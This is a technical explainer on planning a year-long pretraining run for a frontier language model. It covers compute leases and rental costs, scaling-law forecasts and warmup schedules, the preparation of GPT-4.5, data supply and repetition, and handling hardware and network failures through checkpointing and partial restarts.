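Hyperion is the most likely exception. Its first two buildings had roofs in April 2026, and the power should arrive in December. Epoch AI usually estimates that a building is ready 150 days after it gets a roof. On that estimate the buildings would be ready before the power, so Meta could in principle start well before January 2028 if it had the chips. However, the January 2028 date is based on a Meta blog post, and the company has little reason to announce a later date than it expects. A start before July 2027 therefore looks possible but unlikely.

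### Keeping power and chips for twelve months

Colossus 2 had about 280,000 H100 equivalents in October 2025 and almost 1.5 million thirteen months later. A year-long run using only the October chips would have ended with less than a fifth of the site's chips. The developer would have had to decide whether to add each new batch of chips to the run or give it to someone else.

Other users would have wanted them. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor, which makes a coding tool, all use Colossus 2. Cleanview reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for computing through 2029. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the only user of Colossus 1, which has about 280,000 H100 equivalents. If the contract covers only Colossus 1, and all of it, Anthropic pays about $6 an hour for each H100 equivalent. If it also covers part of Colossus 2, the price is lower.

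Renting 100,000 H100 equivalents for a year at $6 an hour would cost a little over $5 billion. The rent is the better measure of what a run costs, even for a company that owns its chips, because an owner that could rent them out at anything near that price gives up the income by training on them. The purchase price gives a much lower figure. Colossus 2 cost about $32,000 per H100 equivalent in June 2026, or about $640 million a year for 100,000 when spread over five years, before electricity, staff and interest.

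User demand can also rise during the year. Suppose a developer has 1 million H100 equivalents and gives 500,000 to the main run, 300,000 to its users and 200,000 to experiments. If use of its products doubles by month 12, users will need 600,000, and the developer will have to find another 300,000, cut the run to 200,000, or turn customers away. Stopping the experiments would free only 200,000 and would delay the next model. A developer can predict its users' chip needs fairly well three months ahead, but much less well a year ahead. Before starting a year-long run, it should therefore have contracts for additional chips, or else begin the run with a smaller share of the cluster.

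The lease should last longer than the run, because testing and rehearsals on the full cluster come first and stoppages may delay the finish by weeks. By then, the owner may have promised the chips to someone else. If a site uses rented generators, their rental contracts and permits have to cover the same period. The power contract also has to allow for a nearly constant load. AI data centres draw 60–80% of their capacity on average because of idle time and maintenance, but a large training run keeps most of its chips busy day and night. If the developer has agreed to cut consumption at peak times, it should count those days as lost training when it sets the finishing date.

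## Settling the training recipe with small experiments and trial runs

While contractors finish the site, researchers use the developer's existing chips to settle the training recipe for the main run. No developer can afford to do a year-long run twice and keep the better model, so almost everything developers know about the main run beforehand comes from training much smaller models.

### Which gains survive at larger sizes

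Researchers usually start from a recipe that has already worked at large scale. They make one change, such as a new optimiser, and train several models of increasing size with and without it. Then they work out how much more compute the old recipe would need to reach the same result.

Suppose change A makes training 1.3 times as efficient at 10²¹ FLOP, 1.2 times at 10²² and 1.1 times at 10²³, while change B makes it 1.1 times as efficient at all three sizes. In the smallest test, A's gain is three times B's. But if both trends continue, A gives no gain at 10²⁴ FLOP and makes training less efficient beyond that, while B still saves about 33 days of a year-long run. A single small test could also have understated the benefit of the transformer, whose advantage grew with compute.

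After testing the changes separately, researchers have to test them together, because two improvements may fix the same weakness. They then test the whole recipe in one or more trial runs and freeze it.

The architecture and the tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens) have to be final at that point, because the architecture determines what the parameters mean and the tokeniser determines how text is converted into the model's input. The end date can stay open if the developer picks a suitable schedule for the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Many schedules lower the rate along a curve that depends on the planned last day. A warmup–stable–decay schedule instead raises the rate at the start, holds it constant for most of the run and lowers it only near the end, so the developer can decide late when to end the run. This is very useful when chips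 may arrive late or fail often.

### Fitting a scaling law

Scaling laws predict the model's loss, a measure of error that falls as the model gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next. The simplest form is

L(C) = E + a × C^(−b)

Here C is training compute, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since no model can predict text perfectly. Researchers find E, a and b by fitting the curve to small models. A more detailed form, from DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022), separates the number of parameters N from the number of tokens D:

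L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The second form also gives the best way to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more data.

The table below extrapolates from invented losses for the small models. The last two rows use the first section's 90-day and year-long runs on 100,000 chips.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 2.200 | Measured |
| 10²³ | 2.050 | Measured |
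| 10²⁴ | 1.945 | Measured |
| 3.1 × 10²⁶ (90 days) | 1.801 | Predicted |
| 1.3 × 10²⁷ (one year) | 1.781 | Predicted |

The loss falls by 0.150 over the first tenfold increase in compute and by 0.105, or 70% as much, over the second. The predictions assume that each further tenfold increase lowers the loss by 70% of the previous drop, so that the loss approaches a floor of 1.70.

They are sensitive to small errors, though. If the third model had scored 1.950 instead of 1.945, the same calculation would put the floor at 1.75 and the year-long run at 1.807. An error of 0.005 in one small model's score would therefore shift the forecast by 0.026, more than the whole predicted gain from training for a year instead of three months. Developers therefore fit the curve to many models and tune each one for its size, since a badly tuned model distorts the fit.

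They also need test text that the model has never seen. If the training data contains copies of it, a change that merely helps the model memorise will look like progress. OpenAI used its own internal code, which is not on the public internet, as one such test.

### How well the predictions have worked

GPT-4 is the best-known public success in predicting a large run's result from small ones. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company predicted the model's final loss on its internal code from models that used at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. It made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using any partial results, and describes it as highly accurate. The report shows the match on a graph but doesn't give the error as a number, so outsiders can't tell exactly how large it was.

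OpenAI also tried to predict how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems, leaving out the 15 hardest. It based the predictions on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They were good at most difficulty levels, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group of problems. On another test, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, and GPT-4 reversed that trend.

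A model's abilities are still harder to predict than its loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalyzed published data on how test scores grow with scale and found predictable growth in only 39% of cases. The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm* reports that OpenAI uses all the models it has trained before to project what to expect of a new one. Even so, GPT-4.5's developers said that it had subtle abilities none of them had foreseen. A planner can have some confidence in the predicted loss of a year-long run, but much less in predictions of what the finished model will be able to do.

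### Predicting what suits a longer run

GPT-4 was trained for about three months. Planners of a year-long run have to extrapolate from small experiments to a longer run as well as a larger one, and the best setting for a short run may be wrong for a long one.

Developers usually warm up the learning rate, starting it near zero and raising it over the first part of the run, because full-size adjustments to an untrained network can make training fail. Some warm up for a fixed number of updates, regardless of the run's length. Others use a fixed share of the run, which makes the warmup four times as long when the run is four times as long.

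Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, tested which is right by training small language models (60 million to 350 million parameters) for up to 128,000 updates. At low peak learning rates, runs needed little or no warmup, regardless of length. At high rates, longer runs usually did best with longer warmups. The best runs overall combined high rates with warmups of 30,000 to 50,000 updates, or 23% to 39% of the run.

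Some runs with longer warmups were behind at first and overtook those with shorter warmups only after both warmups had ended, so anyone who had stopped the test early would have picked the wrong warmup length.

The explanation that Topollai and Choromanska propose is that the loss is steep in some directions and shallow in others. At a high learning rate, each adjustment in a steep direction overshoots the lowest point and lands almost as far up the other side, so the error there hardly shrinks. The smaller steps of a warmup remove it. They also slow progress in the shallow directions, but a long run has time to catch up. The formula they fitted contains both effects:

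L(W, T) = L∞ + A × τ^(−p) + K × τ^(−q) × (W + w₀)^(−s), where τ = T − W/2

W is the length of the warmup and T the length of the run, both in updates. τ is the equivalent number of updates at the full learning rate, counting warmup updates as half because the rate averages half its peak during warmup. A longer warmup lowers τ, which increases the second term, but it also reduces the last term, the lasting error. The constant w₀ keeps the formula defined when there is no warmup, and the other constants are fitted to the data.

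The best warmup grows roughly as T^β over much of this formula's range, with a different β for each model and learning rate. If the best warmup for a three-month run is 10,000 updates, a year-long run at the same speed would need 10,000 with β = 0, 20,000 with β = 0.5 and 40,000 with β = 1.

To test the formula, Topollai and Choromanska fitted it to the first 32,000 updates and used it to choose warmups for longer runs. At 128,000 updates, the loss with these warmups was on average 0.003 above the lowest found. The gap was 0.014 with a fixed warmup of 1,000 updates and 0.012 with a warmup of 10% of the run. 128,000 updates is four times 32,000, just as a year is four times the length of a three-month trial.

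This is encouraging for the method but weak evidence about a frontier run. The fits extrapolate only to longer training runs, and a model of 2 trillion parameters is more than 5,000 times as large as the largest model tested. The shortest warmup that avoided failure also grew with model size, so a warmup that worked for a small model may be too short to prevent failure in a large one.

The study also shows a weakness of testing changes one at a time. Some of the high learning rates failed or looked poor when the warmup was capped at 1,000 updates, but were among the best once the warmup was long enough. A team that sets the warmup first and then tunes the learning rate could choose the wrong value for both.

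### What a rehearsal costs

The table shows how much trial runs of different sizes would take from a year-long main run on 100,000 chips. The costs assume $6 per chip per hour, the rate derived earlier from Anthropic's contract. At that rate, the main run costs about $5.3 billion.

| Compute, as a share of the main run | FLOP | Time on the full cluster | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | 1.3 × 10²³ | 53 minutes | $0.5 million |
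| 1/1,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 8.8 hours | $5 million |
| 1/100 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 days | $53 million |
| 1/10 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 37 days | $530 million |

A rehearsal at a hundredth of the main run's compute still uses more than half as much compute as GPT-4's training. It can show whether the recipe works on the new chips at full width, though 3.7 days is too short to reveal a fault that appears once a month. A rehearsal at a tenth of the main run's compute is a serious commitment. On a tenth of the chips it would take as long as the main run, so the developer either gives it the new cluster for five weeks or runs it for months on an older one.

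None of these trials covers a full year. The closest substitute is to train a small model through the whole schedule. Training a 2-billion-parameter model on all 105 trillion tokens planned for a 2-trillion-parameter model would use a thousandth of the compute, and could finish in about five weeks on a hundredth of the chips. This would test the learning-rate schedule and the order of the data over their full length, but would not show how a model a thousand times larger behaves after nine months.

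### How OpenAI prepared GPT-4.5

The fullest account of preparation for a frontier run is a recorded discussion that OpenAI published in April 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, questioned three people who had built GPT-4.5: Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of pretraining; Amin Tootoonchian, the chief system architect; and Daniel Selsam, who works on data efficiency. The quotations here come from *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, Deciphr AI's machine-made notes on the recording.

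OpenAI began the project because it knew that "a big new cluster" was coming. The goal was a model ten times smarter than GPT-4, though no one can measure that exactly. The team started from a setup close to GPT-4's, which it understood well, and added new features in a careful order. It studied how each feature scaled and wanted only gains that persisted as the models grew.

OpenAI's machine-learning and systems teams began designing the model together six to nine months before the run, earlier and more closely than on previous projects. *Behind GPT-4.5* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultancy's article written with the help of AI, reports that they adjusted, for example, the shapes of the model's matrices so that the chips could multiply them efficiently. OpenAI also had to train across several clusters, because no single one was large enough. It carried out several very large trial runs, one of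 which, according to Hamamoto, focused on making the model and the systems work together at scale. OpenAI has not said how large these runs were or how long they took.

The speakers said that the project had started "two years ago or so" and that work had begun about a year before training. Both can be true because they measure different spans from the same start. Two years before April 2025 is spring 2023, and a year of preparation then puts the start of the main run in about spring 2024.

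| Approximate date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | Project begins | Two years before the discussion |
| Summer or autumn 2023 | Joint design begins | Six to nine months before the run |
| Spring 2024 | Main run begins | A year after the project began |
| 27 February 2025 | Release | OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) |

OpenAI announced in late May 2024 that it had recently begun training its next frontier model. It did not name the model, but the timing fits. So the lead time was about a year and the project time a little under two years. The roughly ten months from the start of the run to the release include post-training and testing, so the main run took no longer than that.

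Even after a year of preparation, the run began with known problems. Tootoonchian said that OpenAI almost always starts runs with many issues unresolved, and that the hard part is not delaying the start unreasonably. At $6 per chip-hour, an idle cluster of 100,000 chips costs about $14 million a day. A developer can justify another week of preparation if it expects that week to shorten the run by more than a week, but this is hard to predict. Mark Chen, then OpenAI's chief research officer, told Kantrowitz in a Big Technology interview just before the release that the company often stops a large run, analyses it and restarts it.

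Most of the effort went into what was new. Altman said that GPT-4.5 had taken hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort. (Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"* applies this remark to GPT-4, but the quotation in the notes is about GPT-4.5.) Paino thought five to ten people could now retrain a model of GPT-4's quality. A developer that repeats a recipe it already knows could probably prepare a year-long run in much less than a year, but it would be starting with older methods.

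### The data a year-long run needs

In the scaling laws Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, the best model size and amount of data grow at about the same rate. Training compute depends on the product of the two, so a run with four times the compute needs about twice the tokens.

The total also depends on how many tokens the developer uses per parameter. Many developers use more than 20, the ratio that makes the best use of training compute, because a smaller model trained on more data costs less to run afterwards.

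| Tokens per parameter | Tokens for the 90-day run | Tokens for the year-long run |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 32 trillion | 65 trillion |
| 52 (the example in the first section) | 52 trillion | 105 trillion |
| 100 | 72 trillion | 145 trillion |

For comparison, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that the usable stock of public human-written text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. On the central estimate, a year-long run on 100,000 chips would need between a fifth and a half of that stock, and no developer has all of it. Selsam said that with GPT-4.5, some kinds of data had already become more of a constraint than compute.

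One answer is to use the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), trained about 400 models and found that up to four passes over the data worked almost as well as the same amount of new text. Their formula for the value of repeated data is

D′ = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))), with R* ≈ 15.4

U is the number of different tokens, R the number of repeats after the first pass, and D′ the amount of new text that would have the same effect. If a developer with 52 trillion different tokens went through them twice, the two passes would be worth about 98% of the same number of new tokens. Four passes would be worth 93%, and 16 passes about 66%. So going through the data twice looks safe. However, the largest models in the study had about 9 billion parameters, and a much larger model can memorise text after fewer passes, so a planner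 should also include repetition in the trial runs.

Synthetic data, meaning text written by another model, can fill part of the gap. It works best where software can check the result, as in mathematics and programming, or where the model only rewords documents that people wrote. Elsewhere it carries over the errors of the model that wrote it.

Generating synthetic data also takes compute. At two operations per parameter for each token, generating 50 trillion tokens with a model that has 200 billion active parameters would take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 1.6% of the compute for the year-long run. If the developer discards nine of every ten tokens and still needs 50 trillion, the share rises to 16%. The share of chip time is higher, because chips generate text less efficiently than they train.

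A year-long run has the advantage of not needing all its data on the first day. The example run uses about 290 billion tokens a day and reaches its last 26 trillion only after nine months. Staff can keep collecting data during that time, but the small experiments that settled the recipe will not have covered the new data.

### How much compute goes to experiments

A small experiment uses a tiny fraction of the main run's compute, but researchers run a great many of them. If they test 300 possible changes with five models each, and each model takes a ten-thousandth of the main run's compute, the tests add up to 15% of the main run's compute. Trial runs, failed ideas and research for later models require additional compute.

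OpenAI's total was far larger. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that most of the company's compute in 2024 went to experiments, and the rest to serving users and training runs. The estimate is based on media reports and covers one company in one year. It also counts all experiments, including those unrelated to the next large model.

If it is close to typical, though, a year-long run is hard to fit into a laboratory's compute budget. The developer in the earlier example gave half of its 1 million chips to the main run and a fifth to experiments. A company that wanted to keep more than half for experiments would have to train the same model on far fewer chips, or accept that its next recipe will be worse.

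### When the recipe is outdated before the run ends

Good preparation takes time, and the recipe becomes outdated in the meantime. If a developer freezes the recipe three months before starting a year-long run, it will be 15 months old when the run ends. If algorithmic progress triples efficiency every year, the newest methods would by then be about four times as efficient as the recipe. For a three-month run with the same freeze, they would be only 1.7 times as efficient.

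Something like this happened to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* reports that, around September 2024, new techniques for training reasoning models made post-training far more productive. By its rough figures, GPT-4.5 cost about $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training would have given the same overall performance. When the techniques appeared, the GPT-4.5 project was about a year and a half old, and most of its pretraining money was probably spent or committed.

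The team could not have foreseen this from small experiments in 2023, because the techniques did not exist yet. The damage was smaller than an outdated architecture would have caused, because a developer can apply new post-training methods to a finished base model. Still, OpenAI had paid for a much larger base model than it turned out to need for that level of performance. Its next major model, GPT-5, used less training compute.

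A developer planning a year-long run can limit this risk by fixing as little of the recipe as possible, as late as possible. The architecture and tokeniser have to be ready for the large trial runs, but the developer can leave the post-training methods, and the amount of compute set aside for them, open until pretraining is nearly over.

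## Keeping a run going through failures

The chips in a large run train in step, so a fault in one chip or cable can stop all of them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of pretraining Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. Meta had planned 47 of them, for maintenance and for changes to settings or data. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. The run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, and engineers had to do significant work by hand only three times, because software handled the other interruptions.

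### How failure rates grow with the cluster

If chips fail independently, doubling the number of chips halves the time between failures. Engineers in OpenAI's podcast episode *Why AI needs a new kind of supercomputer network* (2026) use this rule.

Multiplying the number of chips by the average hours between interruptions gives a figure that can be compared across clusters of different sizes. For Llama 3, it is about 51,000 chip-hours per unexpected interruption. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would stop about every 30 minutes, or about 17,000 times in a year.

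The table does the same for three other figures from Meta. The last two columns are arithmetic.

| Cluster | Time between interruptions | Chip-hours per interruption | Same rate on 100,000 chips | Interruptions in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 chips | 7.9 hours | 8,100 | 5 minutes | 108,000 |
| 16,384 chips (Llama 3) | 3.1 hours | 51,000 | 30 minutes | 17,000 |
| About 32,000 chips | 2.6 hours | 83,000 | 50 minutes | 10,500 |
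| About 100,000 chips | 18 minutes | 30,000 | 18 minutes | 29,000 |

The figures for the two larger clusters come from Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*. They report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers on the 32,000-chip cluster, and the table's figure for that cluster assumes eight chips per server. On the 100,000-chip cluster they report an interruption every 18 minutes, nearly three times as often as that rate implies. They don't explain the difference, but it may be partly because the larger cluster spans several buildings and needs more network equipment. They describe the 18 minutes once as an estimate and once as production data.

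The figure for 1,024 chips, which *TrainMover* (2024) quotes from Meta, implies a failure rate per chip six times that of Llama 3. Rates therefore depend a good deal on the cluster. A planner with 100,000 chips could start by assuming 18 to 50 minutes between failures, then replace that estimate with a measured one after the acceptance tests and trial runs.

### What breaks and how engineers find it

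Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to Llama 3's training, and Meta found the same share on its cluster of 32,000 chips. There, the largest single cause was the memory attached to the chips (23%), followed by PCIe devices, the components that plug into a server's internal connections (18%). Errors in the chips' calculations had once been the main cause but fell to 7% after Meta fixed particular faults and quickly removed malfunctioning chips. Software bugs also caused 7%, and network switches and cables 5%.

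The methods below are ones that Meta, OpenAI and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, describe using.

| Fault | How it shows | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Broken chip, memory or server | An error message, often within a minute | Swap in a spare server and load the latest checkpoint |
| Failed network link | Lost data packets | Send the data another way |
| Hang | Training stops without an error message | Compare what each server is doing and remove the odd ones out |
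| Slow server | The whole run slows down | Find the chip that is last to join each exchange of data |
| Silent corruption | Impossible values, a jump in the loss, or no sign at all | Repeat the calculation, compare the results and remove the server |
| Software bug | A crash, often after a change to the code | Undo the change, then look for the fault |
| Sudden rise in the loss | The loss or the size of the adjustments jumps | Skip the batch of data or change the settings |

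*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tries simple repairs first. In 19 jobs on at least 9,600 chips each, it solved 33% of the failures by removing a server that automatic checks had flagged, 23% by just restarting, and 9% by undoing a recent code change.

Hangs take longer to find, because the standard communication software waits 30 or 60 minutes before it reports an error. ByteDance's system checks which line of code each process has reached. Most healthy servers are at the same line, so the system finds the group of servers that the exceptions share and removes every server in it. This takes out some healthy machines, but it wastes less computing time than leaving thousands of chips idle during a search. After one hang, the system removed six servers, and several days of testing showed that two of them had defective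 chips.

This works only if tested spares are ready. ByteDance uses its machines' failure rate to work out how many spares it needs to cover 99% of cases. By the same method, a cluster of 12,500 servers with Meta's rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day would need about 42 spares if each interruption took one server out for a day. If repairs took a week, it would need about 235, or 2% of the cluster.

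A sudden rise in the loss is harder to interpret, since the cause may be bad data, a bug, an unstable recipe or a faulty chip. ByteDance treats a fivefold jump as an alarm. Llama 3's loss rarely spiked, and Meta never had to intervene to stop the training from diverging. That is encouraging for a well-tested recipe, but the run lasted only about three months.

### Silent data corruption

The most troublesome hardware fault is a chip that returns a wrong result without an error message. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites six interruptions that Meta attributed to this fault during 54 days of Llama 3 training, and Google's estimate of one such event every week or two while training Gemini. At Llama 3's rate per chip-hour, a year-long run on 100,000 chips would have about 250 such interruptions, not counting any undetected corruption.

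Because the chips combine their results at every step, one wrong number can spread to the whole model. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) studied this in models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Some faults made the loss spike briefly. Others produced NaN ("not a number"), an invalid value that spreads through later calculations, or permanently changed the parameters. Detecting suspicious updates and recomputing the latest step largely repaired the damage in these small models.

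An error's initial size is a poor guide to how much it will harm training. According to *TrainSDC* (2026), some errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and do lasting damage. Engineers who act only when the loss jumps will miss some of the harmful errors.

On Meta's cluster of 32,000 chips, numerical faults of this kind caused 37 interruptions, all traced to seven servers. Finding the cause took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than ten million, and engineers used their position in the model to identify the server that held them. Meta also tests single servers by repeating the same short training job with all randomness removed, so any difference between the results indicates a fault.

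ByteDance's last resort for finding a faulty server is to rerun part of the training on small groups of servers, grouped in two ways. For example, with 24 servers numbered from 0 to 23, the first test uses six groups of neighbours, and the fault appears in the group 12–15. The second test puts every sixth server together, and the fault appears in the group 1, 7, 13 and 19. Only server 13 is in both groups. The method assumes that only one server is faulty, which ByteDance has found is usually the case. Only about 1% of failures in the 19 large jobs needed this method.

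### Network faults

A cluster has many more network parts than chips, including millions of optical links in a single building. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) explains that one failed link or switch would often crash a job, or stall it for many seconds while the network computed new routes.

OpenAI, Microsoft and several chip makers have since developed a protocol called Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC). It divides each chip's network connection into four or eight smaller links to different switches, and spreads every transfer over hundreds of paths. If a packet goes missing, the sender resends it on another path and stops using the original path until test packets get through again. Changing paths takes microseconds and doesn't require approval from a central controller.

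*Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes how production training jobs handled network failures. During a pretraining job on 75,000 chips, four switches had to restart. In the one case the paper shows in detail, the job slowed briefly when the switch failed but not when the switch restarted. In a job on 50,000 chips, a faulty optical part repeatedly cut the links to three servers. Training ran about 25% slower for a minute, then recovered without a restart. A job still fails if the optical part on a chip's side cuts out, because all of the chip's links go down together, but this is rare.

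This helps a planner more if the network causes many of the interruptions. On Meta's 32,000 chips, switches and cables accounted for only 5% of interruptions. Timeouts in the communication software accounted for another 9%, and some of those may have had other causes. A network that never failed would therefore have prevented at most about one interruption in seven. The network's share may be higher on larger clusters, but OpenAI has not published how often its jobs stop for other reasons.

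### How often to save

Saving checkpoints more often reduces the work that the chips have to repeat after a failure, but takes more time itself:

share of time lost = time to save / interval + interval / (2 × mean time between failures)

The second term has a 2 because a failure comes, on average, halfway between two saves. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives the standard rule:

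interval = √(2 × time to save × mean time between failures)

If a save stops training for 10 seconds and failures come every 30 minutes, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 10 × 1,800), or about 190 seconds. The run then loses 5% of its time to saving and 5% to repeated work.

A ten-second target is hard to meet for a large model. The optimiser's data take up about six times as much memory as the parameters, so a checkpoint containing both is about 28 terabytes for a 2-trillion-parameter model if each parameter takes two bytes. Split among 100,000 chips, that is only 280 megabytes each, but remote storage may not be able to receive all the data at once.

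Developers therefore avoid waiting for remote storage. *FailBench* (2026) lists several methods, such as keeping copies in other servers' memory and writing to disk in the background. ByteDance copies each server's data to a second server when the network is idle, choosing one that its system is unlikely to remove at the same time as the first. This lets it save after every step while slowing training by less than 0.9%, so a failure loses little more than the step in progress.

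### Why full restarts fail at 100,000 chips

Fast saving does not shorten restarts. If a full restart takes five minutes and failures come every 30 minutes, restarts and 10-second saves together take about a quarter of the time, or three months in a year.

Meta's restarts were slower still. Salpekar and colleagues found that reconnecting 16,000 chips took 17 seconds, but reconnecting 98,000 took about 200 seconds. The first training step after a restart could take several minutes, compared with 20 seconds for a normal step. A full restart took up to 10 minutes, even after much work to shorten it. With a failure every 18 minutes, a 10-minute restart leaves 8 minutes for training, or 44% of the time. The same approach had kept 95–97% of the time for training on 32,000 chips.

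Meta's method restarts only part of the cluster after a failure. In its test, 98,304 chips held 12 complete copies of the model, each spread across 8,192 chips. The copies train on different data and combine their parameter adjustments at the end of every step. When a server fails, the 11 unaffected copies pause briefly and then continue. The affected copy gets a replacement server and downloads the latest parameters from a healthy copy while the others train. In its first step back, it contributes no adjustment but receives the combined adjustment from the others, so it ends the step with the same parameters.

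Salpekar and colleagues calculate that this raises useful time from 44% to 80%. They assume that each failure stops training for three minutes, then slows it to eleven twelfths of full speed for seven minutes. The next table applies those assumptions to other failure rates and shows how long a year's worth of full-speed training would take. It leaves out the time spent saving progress and repeating work.

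| Time between failures | Useful time, full restart | Useful time, partial restart | Calendar duration, full restart | Calendar duration, partial restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | 80% | 93% | 15 months | 13 months |
| 30 minutes | 67% | 88% | 18 months | 14 months |
| 18 minutes | 44% | 80% | 27 months | 15 months |

The 80% figure is slightly optimistic. It is based on a total pause of three minutes per failure, which seems to depend on two fixes that Meta had made but not yet retested at full size. In the test, the cluster stood still for about three minutes when the copy failed and for another 100 seconds when it rejoined. With those measured times, useful time would be about 72%.

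Losing a copy could also affect the model's quality, because each step uses less data while the copy is missing. Meta tested this on 256 chips with models of 3 billion active parameters and saw some fluctuation but no lasting harm. It ran the full-size test only once, and briefly, so the effect of thousands of partial restarts on a very large model is still unknown.

### The troubles of GPT-4.5

Failures can be especially common in the first months on new equipment. In GPT-4.5's training run, they were frequent early on and became much rarer as the team got to know the hardware, according to Deciphr AI's notes on OpenAI's recorded discussion. At one point the estimated time to completion was about two years. The team then solved some of the problems, training sped up considerably, and the whole run took at most ten months.

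During GPT-4.5's training, a single bug caused several problems that looked unrelated. The bug was in a simple summation function in PyTorch, the open-source library on which OpenAI's training software is built, in a part of the code that most users never reach. The run crashed only rarely, perhaps once in a hundred or a thousand steps, so it would have been easy to blame bad hardware. When the team voted on the likely cause, the correct answer got the fewest votes. An engineer found the bug by reading through the code, and fixing it resolved all the open problems at once.

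Tootoonchian, the system architect, said that GPT-4.5 had been at the edge of what OpenAI's old system could keep running, and that the next tenfold increase would need better fault tolerance. He also co-wrote the paper on MRC.

Developers rarely publish day-by-day records of large training runs. Meta did so for OPT-175B, a language model from 2022, by releasing the logbook kept by the engineers on call during training.

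### What a longer run changes

The number of failures depends on chip-hours, so a longer run with the same total compute does not have more. A year on 100,000 chips and three months on 400,000 both come to 876 million chip-hours, and at Llama 3's rate both would have about 17,000 interruptions. But the shorter run would stop every 7.6 minutes instead of every 30, and each stop would idle four times as many chips. Full restarts of five minutes would take up about two thirds of the shorter run's time and about a sixth of the longer one's. For a developer that cannot do partial restarts, this is a strong reason to train for longer on fewer chips.

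Extending a run from three months to a year on the same chips means four times as many failures, but the run loses the same share of its time. It may lose a smaller share, because the difficult first months of a new cluster make up less of the run.

The failure rate could rise again later as the hardware ages. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) explains that silent corruption often comes from hidden defects that appear only under certain conditions or after enough stress over the hardware's lifetime. No developer has published failure rates for one large cluster over a full year of continuous training, so a planner cannot tell whether the early improvement or the later wear matters more.

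The closest precedent among language models is a small, 40-billion-parameter model from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), written while the model was still in training, estimated that the run would take about 215 days. Most interruptions came from hardware problems on the new cluster. Once other users had access, the team also had to queue for free machines after each failure. A developer can avoid that wait by reserving its chips and spares for the whole run.

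Long runs also wear out the people who maintain them. OpenAI's engineers are on call during large runs, and faults that software can't fix wake them at night. Three of the 419 unexpected interruptions in Llama 3's training needed significant manual work. At that rate, a year-long run on 100,000 chips would need such work about 124 times, or once every three days. A small team can put up with that for three months, but a year-long run needs several teams in rotation and written procedures, so that it doesn't depend on a few people who may leave.

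A hidden bug can also do more harm in a longer training run. If a fault starts damaging the model on day 30 and nobody notices until day 200, the developer may have to discard 170 days of training. In a 90-day run, the same fault could waste at most 60 days. The developer should keep old checkpoints as well as the latest one, so that engineers can go back to the last one saved before the damage began. Keeping one a day for a year would take about 10 petabytes for the 2-trillion-parameter model.

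## Changing a run while it is under way

Engineers can use a checkpoint to change a run as well as to recover it after a failure. They stop the training, alter the data, the code or the cluster, and continue from the saved parameters. The original recipe will be 15 months old when a year-long run ends, but developers can update parts of it during the run. Some parts are much easier to change than others.

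| What changes | How engineers do it | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Data mix | Draw later batches from a different mix | Little, if someone has tested the new data |
| End date | Hold the learning rate constant and lower it late | Small if planned from the start, large if the rate has already fallen |
| Context length (how much text the model handles at once) | Continue training on longer texts | Slower training from then on |
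| Number of chips | Add copies of the model and enlarge the batch | Diminishing returns from larger batches |
| Kind of chip | Adapt the software and number formats | Engineering time, and lower utilisation if the model's shapes suit the old chip |
| Architecture | Add parts that have no effect at first, or retrain around a new part | The result may be worse than that of a fresh run |

### Why the end date matters from the first day

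Many developers lower the learning rate along a cosine curve, typically to 10% of its peak. Leaving out the warmup, the rate on day t of a run planned for T days is

rate = peak × (0.1 + 0.45 × (1 + cos(πt/T)))

The learning rate at every step depends on the planned length T, which *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) calls a hidden endpoint. Suppose a developer plans a 90-day run and decides on the last day to extend it to a year. By then the learning rate has fallen to 10% of its peak, whereas on a schedule planned for a year it would still be at 87%.

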